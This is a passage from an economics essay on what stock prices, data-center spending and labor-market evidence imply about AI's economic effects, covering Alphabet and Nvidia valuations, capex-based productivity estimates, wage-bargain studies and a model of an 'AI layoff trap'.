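### The profits behind a valuation

Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost almost 13% of its value on 29 October 2026. The loss was $500 billion (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*), which implies the company was worth about $3.4 trillion after the fall. To justify that value at the 8% discount rate and 3% growth rate from the earlier examples, Alphabet would have to pay its owners 5% of it, or $170 billion, over the next year.

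Alphabet has little cash to spare at the moment. Its capital spending (money for data centers, chips and other long-lasting equipment) was $51.4 billion in the third quarter, more than 40% of revenue. Suppose Alphabet pays shareholders nothing for five years while it builds, and that its payments then grow 3% a year. To compensate shareholders for the wait, the company would have to be worth about $5 trillion after those five years, which means paying out $250 billion in the sixth. If a quarter of revenue is left over for shareholders, revenue would have to reach $1 trillion, twice its current yearly rate.

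| Discount rate | Payment needed in year six | Revenue needed in year six | Yearly revenue growth until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | $191 billion | $0.76 trillion | 7% |
| 8% | $250 billion | $1.0 trillion | 12% |
| 9% | $314 billion | $1.26 trillion | 17% |

Growth of 12% a year for six years is a lot for a company this size, but expecting it doesn't amount to expecting transformative AI. Google's search revenue grew 12% in the third quarter, which disappointed investors because analysts had expected 15%. The extra $500 billion a year would equal about 1.6% of US output, and Alphabet could take some of it from rivals.

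The growth that investors must be expecting rises from 12% to 17% a year if the discount rate is one point higher, and drops to 7% if it is one point lower. The same sensitivity makes the October fall less dramatic than it looks. In the simple formula, the shares would fall 13% if investors cut their long-run growth forecast from 3% to about 2.25%.

Current profits are also an unsafe starting point. Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in the three months to 25 October, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026), or $261 billion at a yearly rate. If Nvidia could pay all of that to its owners and keep growing 3% a year, it would be worth $5.2 trillion with no further boom. But $107.6 billion of its $115.8 billion in revenue came from data centers, so its profits depend on companies like Alphabet continuing to build at this pace. If they slowed down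 and Nvidia's profit halved, the same calculation would value it at $2.6 trillion.

### What spending on data centers implies

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, infer growth from investment instead. They use the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. In June, the companies' forecasts for 2026 totaled about $755 billion, and Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027. Spending plans have risen since. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the October forecasts of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at $720 billion to $740 billion, compared with the $690 billion that Wachter and Wachter assumed for them.

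The central assumption is that companies don't expect to lose money on AI equipment. They keep buying it until the last dollar spent only just pays for itself. That dollar has to earn 15 cents a year for investors, plus 25 cents a year to cover wear because servers last about four years, for a total of 40 cents a year.

Each extra dollar of equipment earns less than the one before it. In the model, companies buy equipment until the last dollar earns 40 cents, and the amount they buy rises in proportion to productivity. If AI becomes twice as productive, they want twice as much equipment. The increase in equipment therefore shows how much more productive companies think AI has become, whether the required return is 15% or some other fixed figure.

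If the $155 billion spent in 2022 replaced a quarter of the equipment then in use, the companies owned $620 billion of it. Call m the factor by which productivity rises. Over 2024 to 2027 the companies replace a first year's wear, expand the stock from 620 to 620m, and then replace a quarter of the larger stock in each of three years. Their total spending is

620 × (0.25 + (m − 1) + 0.75m) = 620 × (1.75m − 0.75).

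Actual and forecast spending over the four years comes to $2,452 billion, which gives m ≈ 2.7.

The estimate for 2027 makes up 44% of that total, and no company has confirmed its part. But the result would hold even if the estimate were fairly far off. m would be 2.4 if spending in 2027 only matched the $755 billion for 2026, and 2.0 if it fell back to the 2025 level.

The AI sector accounted for about 3% of output before the boom. Multiplying its size by 2.7 adds 1.7 times 3%, or roughly 5%, to GDP by 2030, on top of ordinary growth. That 5% is the bottom of Wachter and Wachter's range. To get the rest of the range, they assume a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

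| Further booms by 2030 | Chance | AI share of output | Extra GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| One | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Two | 25% | 39% | 58% |

Only the first row is based on what companies are spending. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it expresses the greatest possible uncertainty about whether a boom will arrive, and they chose the dates with industry forecasts in mind. The 58% figure is therefore the growth that would occur if two outcomes, each given a 50% chance, both happened, and it shouldn't be quoted as growth that the investment data imply. Over seven years, 58% is about 7% a year, far below the 30% that Chow and colleagues require of transformative AI.

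The spending is also well below what some AI executives' predictions would require. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written of millions of AI systems smarter than a Nobel Prize winner. Wachter and Wachter translate this into 300 million extra workers producing $175,000 each. The AI sector's output would then be 22 times what they expect after 2027, an increase equivalent to about three more booms. The five companies aren't yet building for growth on that scale, whatever their executives think of such forecasts.

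### What share prices add to the model

Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate the yearly chance of further booms after 2030. In May 2026 the S&P 500's dividend yield was 1.06%. They put the real discount rate at about 8%, from a 2.7% yield on 30-year TIPS and a 5% premium for risk. By the formula P = D/(r − g), where P is the price, D the dividend, r the discount rate and g dividend growth, investors must then expect dividends to grow about 7% a year after inflation, forever. A boom adds about 170% to AI productivity, so investors would expect average growth of roughly 7% if they put the yearly chance of a boom at 4%, or about one every 25 years.

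This is the weakest step in the argument, because it attributes all expected growth to AI. The dividend yield also understates what companies pay their owners. Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders in its latest quarter. Its dividend of 25 cents a share costs only about $6 billion, and most of the rest went to share buybacks. When a company retires 2% of its shares every year, its dividend per share can grow 7% while its total payout grows only 5%. If 2 points of that 5% are ordinary economic growth, AI has to account for only 3, and the chance of a boom falls from 4% a year to less than 2%.

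Wachter and Wachter's interest-rate results are more useful for interpreting the rest of the evidence. They calculate how rates would change if AI grew to be nearly the whole economy and booms kept arriving at a rate of 4% a year. With risk aversion of 3, the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point because precautionary saving holds it down. The extra return investors demand on shares rises by about three points. Investors could therefore expect average growth of nearly 7% a year without bond yields looking unusual.

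### Could companies be overbuilding?

Companies may spend too much even if none expects to lose money. Suppose a market will be worth $500 billion to whichever company wins it and nothing to the others. Five companies with equal chances of winning can each justify spending $100 billion. Together they spend $500 billion, but only the winner's $100 billion of equipment serves the market. Wachter and Wachter's assumption holds for every company in this example, yet their method would count all $500 billion as equipment that AI's productivity had made worthwhile.

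They discuss such races, citing Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), who show that races to innovate produce too much total investment. As a check, they repeat the calculation for each company as if it would be the only survivor. The implied rise in productivity ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. But this doesn't remove the problem, because a company that expects to take its rivals' customers needs more equipment even if AI gets no better.

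Some bias may run in the opposite direction. Windfall Trust's *Brief #13* notes that the method has to make assumptions about market power. A company with few competitors may build less than it could to keep prices high, and its spending would then understate how productive AI is. But five large companies are building at once to serve overlapping markets, so a race to build seems the more likely distortion.

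Share prices offer a rough test of whether shareholders agree that the spending will at least pay for itself. If they do, news that a company will spend more should not lower its share price. *Magnificent 7 stocks shed hundreds of billions amid AI spending fears* (Revell, 2026) reports that the seven largest US technology companies lost $787 billion in market value in one day in July 2026, after Alphabet and Tesla revealed large spending plans. Uncertainty about the war with Iran also weighed on shares that day, so the fall can't be attributed to spending alone.

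October's results were mixed too. Amazon's shares fell about 7% after it missed forecasts and reported that its free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, had dropped from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Microsoft's shares rose about 4% after it reported 48% growth in its cloud business and less capital spending than analysts had predicted. Investors seem willing to accept high capital spending when they can see the revenue.

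Real demand supports the data center construction. Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, and Microsoft had $627 billion of contracted future business in March. But some of these orders come from AI developers that are counting on rapid growth. Amazon's plans for 2027 depend partly on commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic to use several gigawatts of its chips. If those developers sell less than expected, their orders could shrink just as the data centers open.

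National statistics don't yet show the boom. Luck, in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, finds that slower growth in labor inputs can account for the whole recent pickup in measured US productivity, without any contribution from new technology. This is only weak evidence against Wachter and Wachter, because in their model part of the gain comes after the equipment is installed. Their lowest scenario is still far above the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate of a productivity gain of about 0.7% over ten years, which he built up from the tasks AI can do.

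Earlier building booms give conflicting lessons. Telecommunications investment peaked at about 1.5% of US GDP in the late 1990s, and AI investment will be about 2.4% in 2026. Demand never justified much of the fiber-optic cable that telecommunications companies laid. Wachter and Wachter prefer the comparison with American railroads, which grew from 9,000 miles of track in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916. Railroads have since abandoned about 63% of that track, but mostly decades later, after cars and highways had replaced them. Income per person nearly tripled between 1850 and 1910, partly because of railroads, but many people who invested in them lost money.

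### Why a high price need not mean optimism

If investors buy AI shares as insurance, as Chen argues, their prices can be high even if investors are not optimistic. In the main example, there is a 1% chance each year of a sudden advance that makes the economy 50% larger but halves ordinary investors' share of it. This leaves them 25% poorer (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75), so an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to them. AI companies' dividends then more than triple, while other companies' dividends rise by 20%.

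When these effects combine, investors value the AI dividend in that event at about ten times its present worth, so a 1% chance of it has a large effect on share prices. Chen calculates that AI shares would cost 26.5 times their yearly dividend and other shares 13.3 times, compared with about 9.5 times for both without the risk.

If the insurance explanation is right, AI shares should earn less than others over time. In the two years to March 2026, the shares with the highest AI betas earned much more. This is evidence against the explanation, but not decisive, because the price of insurance also rises while people are becoming more afraid. Chen's model also assumes that investors can't buy much of the wealth AI creates, such as founders' stakes and companies that don't exist yet. If they could buy all of it, they could protect themselves fully and most of the extra price would disappear.

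Share prices can also be high because savings are plentiful. If owners save more as they get richer, as Caballero argues, discount rates fall and share prices rise even without higher profit forecasts.

Uncertainty has a similar effect. The $80 share in the earlier examples assumes that investors are sure of 3% growth. If they instead think growth is equally likely to be 1% or 5%, the share is worth $57 in the first case and $133 in the second, for an average of $95. Expected growth is still 3%, but the price is 19% higher because 5% growth adds more to the share's value than 1% growth takes away.

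Lubos Pástor and Pietro Veronesi built a theory of technological revolutions on this effect in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009). While a new technology is small, its success or failure hardly affects investors' overall wealth, so they demand little extra return for the risk, and the uncertainty pushes prices up. As the technology spreads, the whole economy comes to depend on it, so investors can no longer spread the risk and they demand a higher return. If the discount rate in the example rises to 9%, the two possible prices are $50 and $100, and the average drops from $95 to $75.

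This rise and fall looks like a bubble, even though no investor has made a mistake and the technology has succeeded. Pástor and Veronesi find patterns that fit the theory in American railroads before 1861 and in internet companies between 1992 and 2005. They also explain that nobody could have profited by predicting the fall, because investors didn't know in advance that the technology would spread, whereas researchers looking back at revolutions study only the technologies that did.

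AI spending doubled from 1.2% to 2.4% of US output in a year, so the risk could plausibly start spreading in 2026. The Nasdaq's fall in November fits the theory, but it also fits disappointment about profits. If Pástor and Veronesi are right, AI shares should move more and more closely with the rest of the market as AI spreads. Disappointment confined to AI companies wouldn't have that effect.

### Companies the stock market leaves out

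A technology can also lower share prices before it raises them. US shares lost much of their value in 1973 and 1974 and stayed low compared with national output for about a decade. In *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market* (1999), Jeremy Greenwood and Boyan Jovanovic argue that investors had realised computers would hurt established companies, while the companies that would benefit had not yet been founded or listed. Microsoft, for example, went public in 1986. The 1973 oil crisis is an obvious rival explanation, but their argument shows how an index of existing companies could fall on good news about technology.

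Most of the gains from AI may never reach shareholders. William Nordhaus, in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), estimated that innovators kept only about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. Customers received nearly all of the rest through lower prices. At that rate, an innovation that added $1 trillion to its owners' wealth would be worth about $45 trillion to society. AI developers may keep more if only a few companies can build the best models, or less if open models catch up. Share prices could therefore be modest even if AI brings very large benefits, and high prices may reflect expected market power.

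As of December 2026, OpenAI is the most important AI company that is not publicly traded. Investors can buy a part of it only indirectly, mainly through Microsoft. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, whose share price also reflects the prospects of a search business that AI may be damaging. xAI became part of the rocket company SpaceX in February, and SpaceX filed to list its shares in May. Crusoe and Lambda, which rent out AI computing power, were still private in June and published no audited accounts.

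Anthropic was on this list until November. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed to list its shares on the Nasdaq, but had not yet set a price or the number of shares. The filing made its accounts public. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*, reports revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier. The accounts also show a loss of $80.7 billion, which Franzen warns "needs unpacking". A loss this large relative to revenue is a poor guide to running costs until accounting charges are separated from cash spending.

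The listing gives researchers a daily price for a company whose main business is building frontier AI models. By about May 2027, there will be enough price history for the estimation window of an ordinary event study of Anthropic. The listing also changes Chen's problem a little, because people who fear losing their income to AI can now buy shares in one of the companies that might cause the loss. If some of them had held AI infrastructure shares as insurance and switched to Anthropic, their selling may have added to the November slide in those shares.

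OpenAI publishes no such accounts, so investors still depend on press reports like the one in December about its revenue.

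## When do shareholders gain what workers lose?

A company's profits can grow because it produces more, because it pays its staff less, or because it takes customers from its rivals. The economy gets richer only if companies produce more or free people to do other useful work. Otherwise shareholders gain what someone else loses, but the share price can rise by just as much.

### One price rise, many possible totals

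Suppose a company employs 1,000 customer support workers who each cost $100,000 a year, or $100 million in all. An AI system can do the same work for $30 million a year, so replacing the whole team raises yearly profit by $70 million. With the 8% discount rate and 3% growth rate used earlier, each extra dollar of yearly profit adds $20 to the company's value, so its market value rises by $1.4 billion.

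Whether the economy also gains $70 million a year depends on what happens to the 1,000 people. The table gives three possibilities, then three other ways the company could have earned the same money. All figures are in millions of dollars a year.

| How the company's profit grows | Its shareholders | Its staff | Rivals' shareholders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI replaces staff, who find equally paid work | +70 | 0 | 0 | +70 |
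| AI replaces staff, who find work at 40% less pay | +70 | −40 | 0 | +30 |
| AI replaces staff, who never work again | +70 | −100 | 0 | −30 |
| Staff keep their jobs and produce more with AI | +70 | 0 | 0 | +70 |
| Staff accept lower pay because AI could replace them | +70 | −70 | 0 | 0 |
| The company takes customers from rivals | +70 | 0 | −70 | 0 |

The table assumes that pay in a new job equals the value of the new work, that the AI supplier only covers its costs, and that people who stop working get no value from their free time. The company's market value rises by $1.4 billion in every row, while the total ranges from a gain of $70 million a year to a loss of $30 million a year.

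An event study that also includes rivals' share prices could identify the case in the last row. It can't identify the others, because nobody trades claims on a worker's future pay. Researchers have to look for workers' losses in wage and employment records, which take years to appear.

### Wage bargains and union votes

To check that share prices respond to transfers between shareholders and workers, economists need news that changes workers' pay but little else about the company. New union contracts come close. Abowd (1989) estimated in *The Effect of Wage Bargains on the Stock Market Value of the Firm* that shareholders lose about a dollar for every unexpected dollar a contract gives workers.

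In the working-paper version, *Collective Bargaining and the Division of the Value of the Enterprise* (1987), Abowd collected about 7,700 US contracts from 1976 to 1982. He predicted the cost of each from inflation, unemployment and economic growth three months before the settlement, and treated the difference between the actual and predicted cost as the surprise. He could match 2,228 of the contracts to share prices, and compared each surprise with the change in the company's market value over three months, after allowing for the market's movement. Shareholders lost between 64 and 93 cents for each dollar of surprise cost, and none of these estimates was statistically distinguishable from a full dollar.

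The average share price reaction in the month of a settlement was 0.17%, too small to distinguish from zero. Investors already expected the typical raise, so a researcher who looked only at the average would have wrongly concluded that shareholders don't care what workers earn. The same mistake is easy to make with AI-linked job cuts, for which nobody has a comparable forecast of what investors expected.

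The dollar-for-dollar result depends on the period over which the extra pay is counted. Abowd counted it over the life of the contract, usually three years. When he counted it over nine years, shareholders lost only 11 to 35 cents for each extra dollar of pay. Shareholders' losses also vary widely between settlements. General Motors' contract of October 1979 gave workers $1.3 billion more than expected, and shareholders lost $223 million. AT&T's contract of August 1980 gave workers $530 million more than expected, and the company's market value fell by $3.7 billion, which must have had other causes.

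A vote to form a union is a bigger change than a new contract. Lee and Mas (2012), in *Long-Run Impacts of Unions on Firms*, studied union elections at listed US companies between 1961 and 1999. Where the union won, companies' shares had closely followed those of similar-sized companies before the vote, but fell about 10% behind afterwards. Shares did not fall behind when the union lost or when only a tiny part of the workforce had voted, so a poor benchmark is less likely to explain the result.

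Lee and Mas estimate that shareholders lost $40,522 for each worker eligible to vote, in 1998 dollars. They compare this with a 10% raise for someone earning $25,000, which costs the company $2,500 a year. If the raise is permanent, its present value is about $41,700 at a discount rate of 6%. A transfer from shareholders to workers could therefore explain the whole loss, but Lee and Mas can't tell whether it does. Work rules that reduced output would also have lowered the share price, without giving workers what shareholders lost.

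Companies where the union barely won did no worse than those where it barely lost. Lee and Mas reconcile this with the average loss by showing that losses grew with the union's share of the vote. A union with 90% support can probably demand more than one with 51%.

The full loss from unionization took 15 to 18 months to appear in share prices, so a short event study would have missed it. Studies of job cuts could have the same problem, because investors who need more than a year to work out what a union will cost might need as long to work out what AI will save.

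### The rise in shares since 1989

Transfers from workers to shareholders can also move the whole stock market. *How the Wealth Was Won* (Greenwald, Lettau and Ludvigson, 2025) reports that the real value of US corporate shares per person grew 7.2% a year from 1989 to 2017, or about sevenfold in total. The paper attributes 40% of the increase to a shift of income towards shareholders, mainly at the expense of workers' pay, and only 25% to economic growth. It attributes the rest to a lower price of risk (21%) and lower interest rates (14%). Between 1952 and 1988 the market grew only a third as much, but economic growth accounted for a much larger share of the rise.

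These percentages come from a model of share prices, and a different model would divide the increase differently. They also don't identify what moved income towards shareholders, which could have been automation, weaker unions, foreign competition or greater market power. Still, if the estimates are even roughly right, a stock market boom lasting almost three decades came more from how companies divided their income than from how fast the economy grew. A long boom in AI shares could also come more from a shift in income towards shareholders than from faster growth.

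### Workers' pay after an innovation

Economists have found that workers at an innovating company usually gain a little when its shareholders do, while workers at rival companies lose. Slides for a draft of *Technological Innovation and Labor Income Risk*, by Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, measure innovation by the gain in market value that patents bring. Five years after a one-standard-deviation increase in a company's own innovation, its profits were about 8% higher and its existing workers' earnings were 1.4% higher. After the same increase in rivals' innovation, the company's profits were 4.9% lower and its workers' earnings were 1.9% lower.

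Workers therefore shared more in their company's losses than in its gains. In percentage terms, their earnings rose about a sixth as much as profits when their own company innovated, and fell more than a third as much as profits when rivals did. The average gain of 1.4% can hide large losses for a few people, so it offers only limited reassurance to staff at companies whose shares rise on AI news. The 2020 version of the same work calls innovation by a worker's own company a "mixed blessing", because a skilled worker may no longer suit the new technology. People who left their employer lost the most, and their losses were bigger after innovations that improved how a company worked than after others. AI that takes over office tasks is an innovation of that kind.

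In *Technology and Labor Displacement*, Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) compared the text of major patents with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. They counted a technology as labor-saving if its patent resembled the routine tasks, and as labor-augmenting, meaning that it makes workers more productive, if its patent resembled the non-routine tasks. They then followed individual Americans' earnings between 1978 and 2016, even when people changed jobs.

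Labor-saving technologies lowered the earnings of exposed workers in both offices and factories, regardless of age or relative pay. More than half of the average loss came from people whose earnings fell sharply when they changed employers. So if a company saves $100,000 by cutting a job, the worker's loss depends mostly on how quickly they find comparable work.

Labor-augmenting technologies raised total pay in the affected jobs, mostly because companies hired more people. New recruits earned more, but existing workers earned somewhat less, especially those who were older or better paid than their colleagues, probably because their experience with the old methods had lost some of its value. Workers in the same industry whose tasks the technologies didn't affect earned more after both kinds of innovation.

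Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has so far fallen mainly among the youngest workers. This fits neither pattern in the patent data, where age made little difference to losses from labor-saving technologies and older workers lost the most from labor-augmenting ones. One reason may be that companies have mainly reduced hiring, which affects people who aren't yet on the payroll. Eisfeldt and colleagues used data on hiring and profits, which don't show what the people who weren't hired now earn. A better test would follow the pay of individual workers, both at companies whose shares rose on AI news and at their rivals.

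### What share prices imply about occupations

Borri and colleagues have tried to infer occupations' prospects from share prices. They average companies' AI betas by industry, then give each occupation the average of those industry betas, weighted by the share of its jobs in each industry. If 80% of an occupation's jobs were in an industry with a beta of 0.5 and the rest in one with a beta of −0.5, the occupation's beta would be 0.3.

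They then compare these betas with the kind of work each occupation involves. An occupation one standard deviation higher in non-routine interactive work, such as persuading, teaching or dealing with customers, had a beta 0.16 standard deviations higher. The same increase in non-routine analytical work went with a beta 0.17 standard deviations lower. Interaction and communication skills had the strongest link, at 0.26.

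Borri and colleagues suggest that interactive tasks may benefit from AI, but the betas measure the fortunes of employers rather than employees, so they don't show whether AI will help salespeople and hurt analysts. Retail, which employs many people who talk to customers, had the highest beta of any industry. Retailers' shares might rise with AI use because AI will help shop staff sell more, or because retailers will need fewer of them. The staff would have the same high beta in both cases.

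The method also can't distinguish two occupations found in the same mix of industries, even if AI could do all of one job and none of the other. Existing measures of which jobs AI can do explain less than 2% of the differences in occupational betas. Borri and colleagues don't present their measure as a forecast of job losses. The occupational betas are also noisy because they are calculated from noisy company betas.

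### The AI layoff trap

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue in *The AI Layoff Trap* that, because dismissed workers are also customers, companies racing to replace workers can reduce demand for their products so much that shareholders lose too. The Citrini essay that frightened investors in February 2026 described a similar spiral, but their paper presents it in a model whose assumptions can be checked.

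The model has several identical companies in one industry, and each chooses what share of its jobs to automate. This example uses seven companies and a wage of $100,000, and takes its other numbers from an example in the paper. AI does a job for $30,000 a year, so automating it saves the company $70,000. The dismissed worker recovers 30% of the lost income from a new job or from benefits, and spends half of any income on the industry's products. Each automated job therefore reduces the industry's yearly sales by $35,000, half of the worker's remaining $70,000 loss.

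The company that automates the job loses only a seventh of this, $5,000, because the industry's sales are spread evenly over seven companies. The other six lose the remaining $30,000. Jobs also get harder to automate as a company automates more of them. In the example, the yearly cost of fitting AI to the next job rises by $1,000 with each percentage point of jobs automated.

A company deciding alone will keep going until this cost reaches $65,000, which is the $70,000 saved minus its own $5,000 of lost sales. It stops at 65% of jobs. If all seven companies could agree on a limit, they would count the full $35,000 of lost sales and stop at 35% of jobs.

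| Yearly change per original job | All companies agree on a limit | Each company decides alone |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs automated | 35% | 65% |
| Profit | +$6,125 | +$1,625 |
| Workers' income | −$24,500 | −$45,500 |

Both shareholders and workers do worse without the agreement. The gap between the two automation rates is

ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k

where ℓ is the sales lost per automated job, N is the number of companies and k is how quickly fitting AI to further jobs gets more expensive. A company with no rivals bears all the lost sales itself, so there is no gap. With a very large number of companies, each automates 70% of its jobs, twice the share they would agree on, and in this example the whole gain in profit disappears.

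Companies have reason to cut jobs even if they all foresee the lost sales. A company that holds back still loses sales because of its rivals' cuts, and it also gives up its own savings. An agreement to hold back would not last, since each company could gain by secretly breaking it.

The model also gives a reason to be careful with event studies. If only one of the seven companies automated 65% of its jobs, its yearly profit would rise by $21,125 per original job. Each of the six rivals would lose $3,250 per original job, and their combined losses would offset more than nine-tenths of the gain. An event study of the announcement would show a large positive reaction, but most of it would prove temporary if the other six then did the same.

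Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose taxing a company for each job it automates, by the amount of sales its rivals lose as a result, which is $30,000 here. A tax on profits would not change the company's decision to automate, because it takes the same share whatever the company chooses. A universal basic income would not change the decision either, because it adds to everybody's spending but doesn't alter what a company gains by automating one more job.

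### How much the trap depends on its assumptions

The argument that companies automate more than their owners want depends on dismissed workers not recovering their income. If they found jobs that paid as well as the old ones, no sales would be lost and companies would automate as much as their owners wanted. If the new jobs paid better, companies would automate too little. Evidence from past technologies supports the assumption that income doesn't recover, at least for the people directly affected, although other workers in the same industries earned more.

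The basic model assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If they spent half, each company would still automate 61% of its jobs, compared with 65% in the basic model. Lower wages reduce the incentive to automate but don't remove the gap. More productive AI widens it, because each company hopes to win customers by producing more, and all of them expand at once.

I think the model's weakest point is that it measures money rather than goods. In the basic version, the industry produces as much after automation as before, and the lost demand only lowers the price. The model includes the lower price as a loss to companies but not as a gain to customers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that their measure understates gains in consumption when AI raises output. The same problem affects their claim that automation makes everyone worse off even when output is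 unchanged, since customers can now buy the same goods for less. Workers without an income would still be in trouble, but some of what shareholders lose goes to customers.

The model also covers only one industry. Shareholders and AI suppliers receive the money that workers no longer spend there, and may spend or invest it elsewhere, for example in data centers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect that adding more industries would make the problem worse, because dismissed workers spend less on everything. That is right only if nobody else's spending makes up for the loss. Central banks usually try to make up for it by lowering interest rates, but the model has no central bank.

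They suggest looking for falling profits in industries with mass layoffs, since a technology that cuts costs would normally raise profits. They accept that job losses have been too small for such a fall to show. AI-linked cuts are still a tiny fraction of US employment, so for now the trap is a warning about what could happen if replacement speeds up.

### Who owns the shares?

Workers don't own shares in proportion to their pay. If they did, a transfer from wages to profits would matter much less, because they would receive as owners most of what they lost as employees. The Federal Reserve estimates that the richest tenth of US households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, and the poorer half own about 1%. If $100 billion a year moved from wages to profits, the poorer half would get back about $1 billion at most.

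A worker who fears AI could still buy shares as insurance, as Chen thinks some investors are doing. The model in *Technological Innovation and Labor Income Risk* implies that workers have good reason to want an asset that pays off when innovation hurts them, but holding enough of it would be difficult.

Suppose AI lowers a worker's pay by $20,000 a year for ten years. At a discount rate of 8%, that loss is worth about $134,000 today. If the same advance raised share prices by 20%, the worker would need $670,000 in shares to offset it. If the worker held only AI shares, and they tripled, $67,000 would be enough. But putting that much of an ordinary family's savings into a few companies is a large gamble, because AI may fall short of expectations. The young people who seem most affected so far have also had little time to save.

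Many employees hold shares in their own company, which are close to the worst insurance against lost earnings. When rivals innovate, the company's profits and its workers' earnings fall together, so the shares lose value just when the worker needs the money. Shares in the rivals would be better insurance if the rivals were publicly traded and the worker could tell in advance which would succeed.

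Companies could instead give their staff a share of profits. In the layoff model, this makes companies automate a little less, because workers spend some of the money on the industry's products. Even if all profits went to workers, the seven companies would still automate 61% of their jobs, compared with the 35% they would choose together. No company would share profits voluntarily, since each dollar given away would bring back only about 7 cents in sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that governments would have to require profit sharing.

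## Can prices be used as a forecast of AI?

Investors have been betting on generative AI for four years, long enough to compare some of their early forecasts with what happened. They correctly expected economic growth to stay ordinary but badly misjudged how much the companies building AI would be worth.

### The record since 2023

The 30-year real yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022 suggested that transformative AI was decades away. Chow and colleagues were most confident in this conclusion for the near term. In their model, a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2027, with the same yearly chance afterwards, would have added 13 percentage points to the 30-year real yield. They also used the 1.6% yield and the past link between yields and growth to make a rough forecast that the US economy would grow 2.6% a year over the next decade.

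That forecast has held up so far. In his Mercatus Center interview in March 2026, Halperin put current US growth at 2% or 3%. But anyone who assumed the economy would keep growing at the same rate would have done just as well, so the first four years are a weak test of investors' foresight.

AI became much more capable between 2023 and 2026. In March 2023, GPT-4 succeeded half the time on software tasks that take a person about four minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026). By late 2026, the strongest models often finished tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

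| | Start of 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 30-year real yield | 1.6% | 2.75% (in March) |
| Software tasks AI could often do | About 4 minutes of human work | A day or more |
| Nvidia's market value | About $360 billion | Almost $6 trillion on 6 October, roughly $3 trillion on 20 November |
| Alphabet's market value | About $1.1 trillion | About $3.4 trillion at the end of October |

Nvidia's price at the start of 2023 implies an upper limit on the chance investors gave its later success. If they required a return of 10% a year, they expected the $360 billion company to be worth about $515 billion on average by October 2026. Suppose Nvidia had a chance p of reaching $6 trillion and would otherwise be worthless. Then p × $6,000 billion = $515 billion, and p is about 9%. Nvidia would have been worth something in the other cases too, so investors must have given the $6 trillion outcome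 less than a 9% chance.

Nvidia's rise may have been an unlikely outcome, and Nvidia is an example chosen with hindsight. *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* mentions Alphabet and the chipmaker TSMC as tempting gauges of AI progress. Alphabet's value tripled, which is well above a normal return, but the market underestimated Alphabet by much less than it underestimated Nvidia.

Market prices had a similarly mixed record in an older example. *What does the stock market tell us about AI timelines?*, an essay written after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, noted that Alphabet's shares rose only about 4% over the match, while the Nasdaq rose 2%. It concluded that investors confidently rejected even a 10% chance of superintelligence within ten years. Superintelligence has not arrived, but anyone who took the small rise to mean that AI would matter little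 to business would have failed to foresee the AI boom.

### Did prices lead or lag?

A better test would be whether share prices rose before measured improvements in AI or only afterwards. No published study appears to have tested this. Researchers could compare each quarter's return on AI shares with how far the length of task that AI can do differed from expectations in the next quarter. But there have been only about 15 quarters since GPT-4, so they would probably miss any correlation weaker than about 0.65. They would also need a record of what people had expected, and statisticians still dispute how to measure task length.

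Valuations of private companies offer rough evidence that prices can be poor forecasts of AI. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, lists funding rounds that valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and $965 billion in May 2026. New investors put in $95 billion over those eight months, so the value of the existing business rose nearly fivefold. If the first price had been a good forecast, that value should have risen by about a tenth.

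Anthropic's annualized revenue grew even faster, from over $5 billion to over $47 billion. Investors in September 2025 valued the company at about 37 times revenue, while the later investors valued it at about 20 times. The earlier investors had therefore foreseen some of the growth, but much less than occurred.

Nvidia's price also seems to have followed its profits. When the company's market value approached $6 trillion in October, its share price was near a multi-year low relative to earnings, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia on Verge of Becoming First Company With $6 Trillion Market Value* (2026). One analyst told Fortune in September that Nvidia's results were so good that "nobody believes it can continue".

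Bomey (2026), in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*, reports that Nvidia's share price then fell 47.5% between 6 October and 20 November, although its results stayed strong and it had raised its revenue forecast for 2027. The causes Bomey gives include a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, an investigation into its accounting, and doubts about whether customers could keep spending, none of which is news about what AI can do.

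### How quickly do investors absorb news?

Lopez-Lira and Tang (2026) had language models judge news headlines and found that the judgments predicted later returns, which shouldn't happen in an efficient market. As Borri and colleagues summarize the result, the judgments predicted both the first price reaction and a further drift in the same direction. The study covers company news in general. Slow reactions to AI news are likely to be at least as common, since AI news is harder to understand, and Nvidia's fall a week after DeepSeek released R1 looks like an example.

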